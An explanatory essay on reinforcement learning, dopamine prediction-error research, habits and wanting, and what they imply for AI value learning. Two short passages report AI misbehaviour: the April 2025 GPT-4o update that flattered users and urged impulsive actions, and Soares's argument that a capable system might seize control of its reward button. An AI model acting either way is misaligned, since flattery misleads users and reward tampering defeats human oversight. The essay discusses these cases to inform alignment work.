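# Learning human values from reward-like feedback: what human reinforcement learning tells us about value learning for AI

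## Reward, value and value learning: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from signals that mark outcomes as good or bad. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and chatbots, and psychologists and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to describe how people and animals learn. Value learning is the task of having an AI system find out what people value and act on it. The two subjects are related because a lifetime of good and bad outcomes partly shapes what a person cares about. An AI system learning that person's values observes almost none of this history. It has to learn from the choices, answers to questions, praise, complaints and ratings that the history helped produce.

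Writers in both fields often use the words "reward" and "value" but mean quite different things by them, so the same sentence can be true or false depending on which meaning the reader assumes.

### The reinforcement learning loop

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do in each situation to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody tells the learner (the "agent") which actions are right, so it has to find out by trying them. Everything outside the agent is called the "environment".

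The agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each step the agent observes the current state, which is the information it has about its situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and observes a new state, where it picks again. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board and the action is a move. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and at every step before the game ends.

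The scheme is very flexible. The examples of actions in the textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, range from setting the voltage on a robot arm's motors to having lunch or going to graduate school. Some are purely mental, such as turning one's attention to something.

When the learner is a person, parts of the body count as environment rather than agent. By Sutton and Barto's convention, these include the muscles, the sense organs and the machinery that computes the reward, even though that machinery is presumably inside the body. They place the reward computation outside the agent because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will. For example, a person can pull a hand off a hot stove but can't decide to find the burn pleasant.

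### Return and the value function

An agent that cared only about the next reward would be hopeless at chess, where every move but the last pays nothing. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return from step t onward, each R is a reward, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. An exercise in the chapter sets γ at 0.5 and gives five rewards in a row: −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. Picture a course of swimming lessons, the first one cold and embarrassing and the other four better. The return at the start is

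−1 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.25 × 6) + (0.125 × 3) + (0.0625 × 2) = 2.

Whether it makes sense to go to the lessons depends on γ, even when the lessons and their rewards stay the same. If γ is 0, only the first lesson counts, so the return is −1 and a learner who could get 0 by staying at home would do that. If γ is 1, the return is 12, so the learner would go.

A value function gives, for each state s, the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in s and follows its policy: v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], where E stands for the expected value. A state's value can be lower or higher than its immediate reward, as Sutton and Barto show with a board of 25 squares. An agent moves around the board at random and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One special square gives 10 points and then moves the agent to the bottom edge, where it will probably bump into the edge and lose points. With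 γ at 0.9, that special square has a value of 8.8, less than the 10 points it gives. A second special square has a value of 5.3, more than the 5 points it gives, because it moves the agent to a safer spot with a good chance of reaching more points.

The forecast also depends on the policy. In the same chapter's golf example, where each stroke loses the player a point, a sand trap has a value of minus infinity for a player who uses only a putter, because a putter never gets the ball out. The same sand trap would have a much higher value for a player willing to change clubs.

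The agent has to estimate its value function from experience, typically by adjusting its forecast of reward after each prediction error. A prediction error is the difference between the reward the agent received or newly expects and the reward it expected before. Sutton and Barto liken reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgment of how pleased one is to be in a given situation. Without rewards there would be nothing to forecast, but the agent uses the forecasts to choose its actions.

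This framework rests on what the textbook calls the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. The idea has been useful to engineers, but that doesn't show that it holds for people, and the textbook presents it as a hypothesis.

### Three things called "reward"

In discussions of AI and human values, "reward" can mean the signal a person's brain computes when something turns out well or badly, the feedback the person gives a machine (such as a rating or a click), or the number a training algorithm uses to adjust an AI system. We call these brain reward, feedback and training reward.

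Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot takes her side. She feels vindicated, and that pleasant feeling accompanies brain reward. She may then click the thumbs-up button, which is feedback. Months later, the company may use her click, along with many others, to calculate a training reward for the next version of the chatbot. But she might have felt vindicated without clicking anything, or clicked out of politeness. The company also decides how much clicks count relative to everything else it measures, and it might give hers almost no weight.

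Something like this happened on a large scale in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, covering such things as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout.

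This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, but the case clearly shows how far the three can differ. The clicks may well have been sincere, but a click records, at best, how the user felt about an answer at that moment. In tests before the launch, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment.

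### Reward, value function, preference and values

When a man who is trying to give up smoking takes his first drag, the relief he feels is a reward. His brain has learned to predict that stepping onto the balcony after lunch will soon bring relief, and that prediction is part of his value function. If he is offered a cigarette or a piece of gum and takes the cigarette, an economist would call that a preference. But when asked what he cares about, he talks about his daughter, and about not wanting to be someone who needs a cigarette. Those are his values in the everyday sense, the ones that researchers in value learning want an AI to learn. How they relate to reward, value functions and preferences is disputed. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that preference, the obvious candidate, is an inadequate definition of values, and then suggests that values are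 a product of past rewards.

Preference is the obvious candidate for defining value because economics and decision theory have a precise account of it. Given any two options, an agent prefers one or ranks them equally, and if its rankings obey certain axioms, a single utility function can represent them all. Psychologists have known for decades that people violate these axioms, but Sotala sees a bigger problem. Preference, defined this way, describes what an agent chooses in a given situation without explaining why. Economists like this because they can model behaviour from observed choices alone, but someone who wants to learn values needs the reasons behind those choices.

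The smoker, for example, wants the cigarette and also wants not to want it, and a ranking of cigarette over gum leaves out the second desire. Sotala adds a task from developmental psychology called Less Is More. Children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and they know they will get the treats from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. Anyone who inferred their preferences from the pointing would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The psychologists did not report how the children reacted to their repeated failures, but Sotala presumes they were unhappy, which seems a safe assumption. A defender of preferences can answer that the pointing shows poor self-control and no real preference for two treats. That is surely right, but it explains the choice by what happens in the child's mind.

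Changing values cause a similar difficulty. A preference function can represent them formally, because it takes the agent's state as an input and can return different choices for different states. But it doesn't describe how a person gets from one state to the next, so nobody can use it to work out what the smoker will care about five years after quitting.

Sotala uses a case from legal history to illustrate how values apply to new situations. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned all the space above the land. Under that rule, every aeroplane flight would have trespassed on thousands of properties. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. The law plausibly changed because landowners lost little that they cared about, while everyone gained a new way to travel. Reasoning this way requires knowing why people wanted the old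 rule. A record of landowners' choices before 1900 isn't enough, because none of those choices involved aeroplanes.

People care about much more than they can show in their actions, so an AI system has to predict the rest of their values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He is fairly hopeful because he thinks that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, and that a system that modelled this structure could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If he is right, progress on the problem depends on understanding how the mind forms values.

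A choice may also reflect no preference at all. Some options are hard to compare, such as two careers that are good in entirely different ways, and a person may simply have to pick one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behavioural data cannot reveal someone's values in such cases, though it accepts that a system with enough good data could learn to imitate how people respond to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and recommends that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of targeting preferences. *Hard Choices* replies that such standards can also conflict in incomparable ways, which looks like a fair objection.

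### The value-learning problem

Sotala describes the problem as building AI systems that first learn human values and then act on them. The second step is easy to overlook. Soares (2015) observes in *The Value Learning Problem* that people understand the evolutionary purpose of sex and still use contraceptives without qualms. In the same way, a machine could understand exactly what its makers intended and have no motive to do it, so the makers have to build that motive in.

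It is hard to write down a goal for an AI system directly, because nobody can list in advance everything the goal should include, and a strong optimiser will often push whatever is left out to an extreme. Soares discusses an early proposal to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then have a more powerful system bring about as much recognised happiness as it can. Taken literally, this goal favours vast numbers of easily made dolls that mimic happy people, a flaw the proposal's author later acknowledged. Soares argues that putting a person in charge of a reward button does not solve the problem either, since a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it could seize control of the button. The system therefore has to learn what people value, but Soares raises the psychological worry that people have poor introspective access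 to their own goals.

Most attempts to learn human values use one of two families of methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees a person's behaviour but not the rewards, and tries to infer the reward function (the rule that assigns a reward to each state and action) that the behaviour serves. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that the method usually assumes that the person acts close to optimally, and that it cannot recover the exact reward function.

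Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has been used far more in practice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula for predicting preferences from these scores. The probability that a person prefers the first of two answers is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores therefore mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means a probability of about 88%.

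Lambert acknowledges that the reward model is at best a proxy for what developers want, and he treats RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF also shares many of the problems of black boxes. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats a common complaint that current methods treat preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as if they were the same for everyone and never changed. A reward model is more than a list of past rankings, because it also scores answers that nobody has compared. But the comparisons alone do not show whether it extends people's judgments for the reasons people would give.

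### From an outcome to an observer's guess

Both methods start at the far end of a chain that runs from outcome to reward, learning, values, report and behaviour, and finally an observer's inference. Suppose a boy mends a neighbour's bicycle and the neighbour is delighted. The boy's brain turns that outcome into reward. Through years of learning, he mends more things, gets better at it, and becomes drawn to broken machines. By forty he cares about being useful and hates to see things thrown away. When asked why he became a mechanic, he says the pay was decent, and he spends his Saturdays in the shed. An AI system has to infer what he cares about from that one answer and his calendar. But different rewards could have led him to spend his Saturdays the same way, and another boy might not have found the neighbour's delight rewarding.

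## How people and animals learn from good and bad outcomes

Before the boy with the bicycle can come to care about being useful, he has to learn which of his actions lead to praise. Psychologists have mostly studied a simpler form of this learning, in which they give an animal a signal followed by food and watch how it comes to expect the food. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin found that closeness in time isn't enough for an animal to link the two, contrary to what psychologists had at first assumed.

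*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a version of the experiment in which a rat repeatedly sees a light and then gets food, until it expects food whenever the light comes on. The experimenter then adds a sound, so that the light and sound come on together before the food. The sound is just as close to the food as the light is, but the rat behaves as if the sound predicted nothing. Psychologists call this "blocking", because what the rat already knows about the light blocks it from learning about the sound. Learning resumes if the experimenter changes the amount or kind of food when adding the sound (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). The rat seems to learn from an outcome only to the extent that the outcome surprises it.

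### The prediction error, step by step

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this idea into a formula. For a single signal it comes to

V ← V + α(R − V)

where V is the reward the animal expects after the signal and R is the reward it gets. The difference R − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards what happened.

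Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, and its learning rate is 0.2. At first it expects nothing, so the error is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.20. The second drop gives an error of 0.80. A fifth of that is 0.16, so the estimate rises to 0.36. The third error is 0.64, and the estimate reaches 0.488. The juice is the same every time, but each drop changes the estimate less than the one before. After twenty drops the estimate is about 0.99. If the juice then failed to arrive, the error would be about −0.99 and the estimate would fall to 0.79.

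When several signals appear together, the animal compares the reward with the sum of their estimates. This explains blocking. The light's estimate is already 1 and the sound's is 0, so the total is 1, the food causes no error, and the sound's estimate stays at 0. If the experimenter doubles the food, the error is 1 and both estimates rise by 0.2.

Dudhabhate and Costa point out some gaps in the rule. It treats each trial as a single event, so it can't describe what happens at different moments within a trial. It also doesn't explain why animals are slow to learn about a signal they have often encountered without any consequence.

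Sutton and Barto extended the rule in the 1980s so that a learner could update its estimates from moment to moment. Schultz and colleagues explain the need for this with a rat in a maze. The rat takes a wrong turn and runs into a dead end many steps later, so how can it know which turn was to blame? This is the problem of credit assignment. The rat could remember every turn until the end of the run and then go back over them all, but Sutton and Barto found something easier, which is to compare each forecast with the next one:

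δ = r + γV(next moment) − V(this moment)

Here δ (delta) is the temporal-difference error, r is any reward that arrives at this moment, and γ is the discount rate from the previous section. The learner adds a fraction α of δ to its estimate for the present moment. The error can be positive before any reward arrives, because an improved forecast is enough. A rat that turns a corner into a familiar corridor near the food gets a positive error and can credit the turn immediately.

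Now suppose the monkey sees the light, waits a second, and then gets the juice. The table below uses a learning rate of 0.2 and no discounting. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so its forecast before the light stays at 0.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error during the wait | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
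| 4 | 0.104 | 0.384 | 0.512 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and the monkey raises its estimate for the moment just before the juice to 0.20. On the second trial, the estimate rises by 0.20 between the light and that moment. The monkey adds a fifth of this rise, 0.04, to its estimate for the light, so the light itself causes a small error on the third trial. Over many trials, the error moves back from the juice to the light. A light with an estimate of 1 can then produce learning about whatever comes before it, much as the juice did at the start.

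### Dopamine in monkeys and people

Schultz and colleagues argued in 1997 that certain cells in the monkey's midbrain behave much like this table. The cells release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other brain cells respond and how the connections between them change. The recordings came from single cells in a monkey that was learning to touch a lever when a light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the cells fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the cells' firing fell below its resting rate at the time when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the monkey's surroundings changed at that moment, so the dip must reflect an expectation of juice at that time. Juice that came half a second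 early or late set off a burst again.

Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine cells responded in these ways. They responded to a small piece of apple much as they did to juice, so the signal seems to reflect how good an outcome is but not what the outcome is. Schultz and colleagues saw that this would be a problem for an animal with nothing else to learn from. It might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

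Recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning. Dudhabhate and Costa describe stronger evidence from a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, who used light to activate dopamine cells in rats during a blocking procedure. The rats learned about a signal they would otherwise have ignored. Other researchers have silenced the cells and produced the effects of a disappointing outcome. Dudhabhate and Costa think the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They add that it is clearest in the pathway to the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, and that many dopamine cells elsewhere behave quite differently.

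The evidence in people is less direct. Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, gave 13 healthy volunteers L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and 13 others haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. In a scanner, they repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols. With one pair of symbols, the better choice won £1 on 80% of trials and the worse choice on 20%. With another pair, they could only lose money, and the worse choice did so on 80% of trials and the better choice on 20%. The L-DOPA group won £66.70 on average, and the haloperidol group won £61.00. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they lost (£26.70 and £28.90).

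In the scans, the striatum responded more strongly to prediction errors under L-DOPA, but only when the volunteers were playing for gains. Pessiglione and colleagues took the response of an earlier placebo group as equivalent to £1 and estimated that a £1 win had the effect of £1.29 under L-DOPA and £0.71 under haloperidol. When they put these values into an update rule of the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's and kept everything else the same for both groups, the rule reproduced the difference in the groups' choices.

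But the groups were small, and the main comparison was between two drugs with opposite effects. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* stresses both points and reports contrasting results for L-DOPA. Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct check in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*. They tried to replicate the part of the experiment where people could win, giving each of 31 men L-DOPA, haloperidol and a placebo on different occasions. The men earned an average of 39.7 rewards on L-DOPA, 39.6 on haloperidol and 40.8 on the placebo. These averages provide no evidence that either drug affected learning.

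Chakroun and colleagues think they may have missed the effect partly because they left out the trials with losses. Their doses were also a little higher, and haloperidol is awkward to use here because low doses may increase dopamine release. They did find that both drugs lowered the decision threshold, the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing. So dopamine may change what people choose without changing what they have learned, and researchers who measure only winnings could easily confuse the two. The human drug studies support the prediction-error account much less firmly than the animal experiments do.

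### Learning by the clock

The learning rate of 0.2 in the monkey example was arbitrary. In most versions of the theory, researchers adjust the learning rate until the formula fits the data. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that the learning rate in mice is proportional to the time between rewards.

Burke and colleagues played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone, followed about a second later by a drop of sugar water. The next tone came about a minute after the last drop for 19 mice, and about ten minutes after for another 19. Both groups spent about an hour a day in the experiment, so the first got 50 drops a day and the second got 6. A mouse counted as having learned once it began to lick at the tone, before the sugar water came. This took an average of 94 pairings in the one-minute group, leaving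 out two mice that never learned, and 8.8 in the ten-minute group. The two groups therefore took about the same total time to learn, even though the one-minute group received about ten times as many drops in that time.

The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern. It appeared before the mice changed their behaviour, after an average of 36 pairings in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group. Mice with gaps of 30 seconds or 5 minutes also fitted the rule. The rule did not hold for the five mice with an hour between rewards, which needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

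A mouse that gets only six drops a day may learn more from each one because it finds each drop more exciting, or because it sleeps after only a few experiences. To test this, the researchers gave another 18 mice six drops a day, but only a minute apart. These mice learned as slowly per drop as the original one-minute group. To separate the timing of rewards from the timing of tones, the researchers then gave ten mice a tone every minute but sugar after only half of the tones. The eight that learned needed 45 rewards, close to the roughly 44 expected if the gap between rewards mattered and well below the roughly 91 expected if the gap between tones mattered.

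Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which the animal learns backwards. When sugar arrives, the mouse looks back and registers whether a tone came first. Over time, this gives it the probability of a tone given sugar, which it has to convert into the probability of sugar given a tone. Bayes' rule does this:

p(sugar | tone) = p(tone | sugar) × p(sugar) / p(tone)

If the mouse heard twenty tones, and a tone came before each of ten drops, the chance that a drop follows a tone is 1 × 10/20, or one half.

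The rule about timing follows because both parts of this calculation have to cover the same stretch of the past. The mouse can continuously track how often tones and drops occur, but it updates p(tone | sugar) only when it gets sugar. If drops are rare, each one has to change the estimate more so that the estimate covers the same period. For example, a mouse that gets a drop every minute and moves its estimate 2% of the way toward 1 each time will get from 0 to about 0.18 in ten minutes. A mouse that gets one drop in that time and moves its estimate 20% of the way will reach 0.20.

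The model comes from the same research group as the experiment, so its good fit is unsurprising. The group also tried a temporal-difference model with the learning rate scaled by hand to the time between rewards, and it came fairly close to the mice's behaviour. Burke and colleagues reasonably object that nothing in the theory justifies the scaling, but this does not refute the temporal-difference model.

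Another of their results is harder for the standard theory to explain. In the monkey table, if the juice failed to arrive on the third trial, the error would be −0.36, while the light on that trial causes an error of only 0.04. So a dip for missing juice should appear at least as early as a burst for the light. But in the mice that got sugar half the time, the burst for the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip for missing sugar only after about 107. Burke and colleagues accept that a modified temporal-difference model might explain this if the animal learned the link between tone and reward before it learned the reward's timing.

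Much of the older account still holds, since the mice still learned to expect sugar and dopamine still came to respond to the tone before the mice acted on it. But the experiment is strong evidence against the assumption that each experience closes a fixed fraction of the gap, and it gives some reason to doubt that the dopamine response is a temporal-difference error at all. The experiment concerned a simple link between a sound and sugar, so it does not show whether ten compliments in one afternoon do any more for a child than one. Burke and colleagues suspect that practice matters in learning a skill for other reasons, such as the need to tell similar sounds or movements apart.

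### Repetition without reward

A second challenge to the standard account is evidence that some dopamine signals track movement rather than reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of high or low tones, and then go left or right for a reward depending on which they heard. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when the mice were rewarded and dipped when they were not, as the standard account predicts. In the tail of the striatum, further back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and rewards barely changed it.

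This second signal shrank as the mice practised, and changes in how they moved could not account for the decrease. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mice made a familiar movement after an unfamiliar sound. Rewards larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on it. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. They call it "value-free" because it doesn't depend on how well the action turns out.

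A simplified version looks almost the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with H for the strength of the link between a sound and an action:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

The 1 now means that the mouse performed the action. If a mouse goes left three times after a low sound, with a learning rate of 0.2, the link rises to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.488, just as the monkey's estimate did. But the link rises by the same amounts even if the mouse gets no reward on any of the three trials.

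The researchers tested whether the signal has this effect by triggering dopamine release in the tail while mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the choice that the stimulation had accompanied. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect. The mice also didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation, so it doesn't seem to have been pleasant or unpleasant.

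In simulation, a mouse that learned only in this way started by choosing at random and kept repeating its random choices. When the researchers added a system that learned from reward, the simulated mouse found the right answers, and then learned faster than it would have from reward alone. Real mice showed a similar shift from reward learning to repetition. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum made no significant difference early in training, but began to affect choices consistently once a mouse was getting more than about 65% right, and mattered more as it became an expert.

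The reward prediction error is still needed to start learning, but the experiment undermines the assumption that an animal's reliable actions are all driven by the reward it now expects. An action may begin because of an expected reward and then become established through repetition. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that habits form this way, but they also found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats, and they don't yet know how the two functions are related.

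Dudhabhate and Costa list other findings that don't fit the temporal-difference theory, including evidence that dopamine helps animals learn connections between things when no reward is involved. They expect researchers either to improve the theory significantly or to give it up. Even if researchers give it up, they may well keep the idea of prediction errors, but apply it to predictions about the world in general and not just about reward. Animals certainly learn about the world without reward. In work going back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, they explored places that held no reward and used what they had learned when a reward was available later.

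### Habits and plans

In model-free learning, an animal estimates the value of each action from its past success. In model-based learning, it learns what leads to what, so it can predict an action's consequences and judge them when it chooses. Model-based choices take more time and effort, but they can adjust immediately to new information, while model-free estimates change slowly.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. A model-free rat has stored a value for pressing the lever, such as 0.9. A model-based rat has learned that pressing the lever produces pellets and, separately, that pellets are good. Both rats press the lever, so to tell them apart, the experimenter has to make the pellets unpleasant without letting the rat experience that pressing now leads to something bad.

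Adams and Dickinson (1981) did this in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*. After rats had learned to press a lever for food, they made some of them ill after eating it, away from the lever, until those rats no longer wanted it. They then gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered food. If it had, a model-free rat would have gotten a bad outcome, registered a prediction error, and lowered its estimate of the value of pressing. Without the food, it had no way to learn that pressing had become a bad idea. The rats that had been made ill pressed less than those that still liked the food, so they must have been using what they knew about the consequences.

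Adams (1982) then found that longer training could remove the effect. Rats that had earned 100 rewards before the food became unpleasant pressed less afterwards, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing the lever that used to produce the food, even though they rejected the food when they got it. Psychologists took this persistence as the defining sign of a habit. Either a stored estimate of reward or a link strengthened by repetition alone could explain it, and the devaluation test can't distinguish between them.

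*Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (Daw et al., 2011) introduced the most widely used test for people. The participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a pink screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On the second screen the participant makes another choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the participant does better by continuing to learn.

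Trials on which something unusual happens help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a participant picks A, which usually leads to the blue screen, but lands on the pink screen and wins. A model-free learner credits A because A came before the win. If its estimate for A was 0.5 and its learning rate is 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.6, and the learner becomes more likely to pick A again. A model-based learner concludes that the pink screen is good and that B is more likely to lead there. If it now thinks that pink leads to a win 60% of the time and blue 40%, then B is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 and A only 0.46, so it switches to B.

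The 17 participants used both model-free and model-based learning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect depended on whether the route to the win had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. In the scans, signals in the ventral striatum also reflected model-based forecasts, although many researchers expected to find a purely model-free prediction error there. Dudhabhate and Costa report that the dopamine response to a reward drops immediately when that reward is made less desirable, which would not happen if the response depended only on a stored average of past rewards.

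Some of this mixture may come from people who were planning with a mistaken idea of how the task worked, rather than acting out of habit. In *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) used a clearer story to explain how the first choice led to the second, and participants' choices became mostly model-based. A researcher who sees only the choices can easily confuse such planning with habit.

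Habits have proved hard to produce in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained volunteers to press buttons for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Volunteers who had trained only briefly then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. But de Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments, one of them modelled on that study, in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to changes in the outcome's value.

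People clearly do have habits, such as driving to their old office on a day off. Experiments may fail to produce them because a few days in a laboratory is too short, or because people who know they are in an experiment pay unusually close attention. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise a set of responses for days and then learn new ones. The old responses came out when people had to answer very quickly and disappeared when they had a little longer to think, so the habit was there but planning usually overrode it. The failed experiments do show that repetition is poor evidence of habit, because someone who does the same thing every day may be choosing it afresh each time.

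### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that how strongly a person or animal is motivated to get something, which they call "wanting", can differ from how much pleasure it gives, which they call "liking". They measure liking in rats by facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and human babies react in much the same way.

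Berridge and Robinson (1998) destroyed almost all of the dopamine in rats and found that the rats would no longer seek food or even eat it, and would have starved without help. But the rats still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths. They seemed to like the sugar without wanting it. On this view, dopamine has more to do with wanting rewards than with enjoying them. This also fits Pessiglione and colleagues' point that some people with Parkinson's disease develop compulsive gambling, overeating or sexual behaviour when they take drugs to replace lost dopamine.

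In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, a solution much saltier than seawater would flow into their mouths. The rats hated it and learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies lose sodium, which creates a strong appetite for salt. The rats had never been short of salt before. When the lever next appeared, with no salt solution this time, they rushed over and nibbled it.

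A stored estimate of past reward can't produce this behaviour, because all the rats' experiences with the lever had been bad. Ordinary planning also has trouble explaining it if it works by recalling how an outcome tasted, because the rats could only recall salt as disgusting and had not yet found out that it would now taste good. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how attractive a signal is each time, by combining what the signal predicts with the body's present state. Dayan and Berridge (2014) later discussed this as a kind of model-based learning, since the rats must have known that the lever meant salt in particular. It differs from deliberate planning, though, because the rats did not need to foresee pleasure before they were drawn to the lever.

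Schultz and colleagues noted in 1997 that the reward an animal attaches to a stimulus depends on both its experience and its internal state. In the salt experiment, a change in internal state had such a strong effect that even an observer who had watched the rats for weeks, and was confident that they valued avoiding the lever, would have been wrong within a day.

### Several explanations for one act

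The smoker from the previous section steps onto the balcony after lunch and lights a cigarette. He may have done this so often that finishing lunch is enough to get him out of his chair. He may have thought about the afternoon ahead and decided a cigarette would help him get through it. Or he may have seen the lighter on the table and felt an urge to smoke, even though he hardly enjoys it any more. He may not know which it was, and it could easily have been all three.

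These explanations predict different behavior. If he learned that the cigarettes contained no nicotine, he would stop immediately if smoking was part of a plan that depended on nicotine, but he might keep going to the balcony for weeks if it was a habit. Putting the lighter in a drawer might be enough to deal with the craving, but would do little to change the plan. An AI system trying to help him would need to know which explanation was right, and it could not learn this from a record showing that he smoked at ten past one each day.

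For the same reason, "the reward he is maximising" may not refer to any one thing. It could mean the past relief built into a stored estimate, the relief he foresees, the pull he feels now, or the pleasure he will actually get, and these can rank the cigarette differently. If he smokes purely out of habit, he may not currently be pursuing any reward. A single reward function, perhaps a weighted sum of the four, can still fit his choices, and a later section covers how many such functions would fit equally well. But the weights would change with practice, how rushed he was, and how long it had been since his last cigarette. A sum fitted to his choices at lunch might predict what he does at lunch tomorrow quite well and still be a poor guide to what he would want help doing.

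## What the brain counts as a reward

The formulas in the previous section started from a reward that was already a number, such as 1 for the monkey's juice. A real monkey's brain has to detect the juice and turn it into a signal that can drive learning. The same drop may produce a strong signal in a thirsty monkey and hardly any in one that has just drunk its fill. It is fairly easy to see why a thirsty animal's brain would treat juice as a reward, but harder to see why a boy's brain would do the same with his neighbour's delight over a mended bicycle, which neither feeds him nor keeps him warm.

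### Evolution and the empty boxes

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the reward function as something that evolves, much as teeth and claws do. An animal's fitness is its success by the standard of natural selection, such as how many surviving offspring it leaves. The animal never sees this score. It learns only from its rewards, and natural selection favours the reward functions whose owners happen to do well. The optimal reward function is therefore

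R* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the whole life of an agent that learns from reward function R, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The average, E, covers all the environments the agent might be born into, and "arg max" picks out the R that makes this average highest. Nothing in the formula requires the rewards to resemble fitness.

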